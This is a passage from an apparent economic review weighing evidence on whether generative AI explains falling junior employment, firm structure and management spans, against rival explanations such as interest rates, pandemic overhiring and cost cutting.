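The fall in junior employment fits basic autonomous AI better than advice-only AI. In the advice-only model, people move into routine work, while basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and turns the best workers into solvers. Hosseini and Lichtinger did find slightly more promotions, but these were few compared with the juniors whom firms never hired. Everybody in the main model finds work, so it doesn't cover graduates who can't get a first job.

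In the model, basic autonomous AI should also create more two-layer firms and make the largest firms smaller. The growth in new ventures and the small size of AI-native startups are consistent with more two-layer firms. There is no sign that the largest firms are shrinking, since they use AI most and no study here finds that their output has fallen. This isn't decisive evidence against the model, because its "firms" are teams, and a large company's teams could shrink without outsiders noticing. The data also don't show the one-person firms with very large output that advanced autonomous AI should create, and teams still make the most successful new products.

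Xu and colleagues predict that spans of control narrow at first and widen as AI improves. Managers' share of employees rose at firms that spent little on AI and fell at firms that spent a lot. This resembles the predicted pattern, but one group consisted of large firms and the other of small ones. To test the prediction, researchers would need to follow individual firms as they moved from light to heavy use.

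The evidence so far fits Farach's model fairly well. Employers wanted less routine coordination but about as much conflict resolution, the kind of work he expects to limit how many people a manager can supervise. The evidence can't show where that limit lies or whether later AI will remove it.

The main test of the theories about copying and codification would be whether generative AI has increased concentration or brought more sites under one owner. Large firms use AI more, as one would expect if they can spread the cost over more sales. However, the firms that spend the most on AI per employee are small, so it is too early to say whether large or small firms will gain more.

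### Interest rates, the pandemic and cost cutting

Generative AI's effect on junior hiring is hard to separate from other changes that happened at the same time. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies were correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have led firms to recruit fewer juniors, who cost money to train before they become fully productive.

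Hosseini and Lichtinger tested both explanations. The fall in junior employment remained when they compared firms within the same industry, and they found no evidence that junior employment at adopters had been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. In the eight quarters before each firm first advertised an AI role, its junior employment had followed the same path as at other firms.

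These tests make interest rates an unlikely explanation for the whole fall. Overhiring during the pandemic is harder to rule out, because the firms in an industry that hired too many graduates in 2021 could be the same ambitious firms that advertised AI roles in 2023. The timing also casts doubt on automation as the cause, since junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover.

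Firms also have reasons to blame AI for ordinary cost cutting. American employers attributed a record 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to figures in Lichtenberg's article. AI's ability to replace people can't have fallen that much in five months. The count depends heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them, and by October they more often cited market and economic conditions. It also leaves out firms that quietly stop hiring.

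*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an American job market in which firms hire and dismiss few people. Such a market is hardest on young people, who need to find jobs, and it could reduce junior employment even if AI had no effect. But it should affect firms whether or not they use AI, so it explains a national fall in junior jobs better than it explains a gap between firms that use AI and those that don't.

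Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI, even if it does none of the work those staff did. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. This is most plausible at technology companies that are spending heavily on data centres. Their payrolls could shrink without any change in how many people each manager supervises or which problems staff can solve alone.
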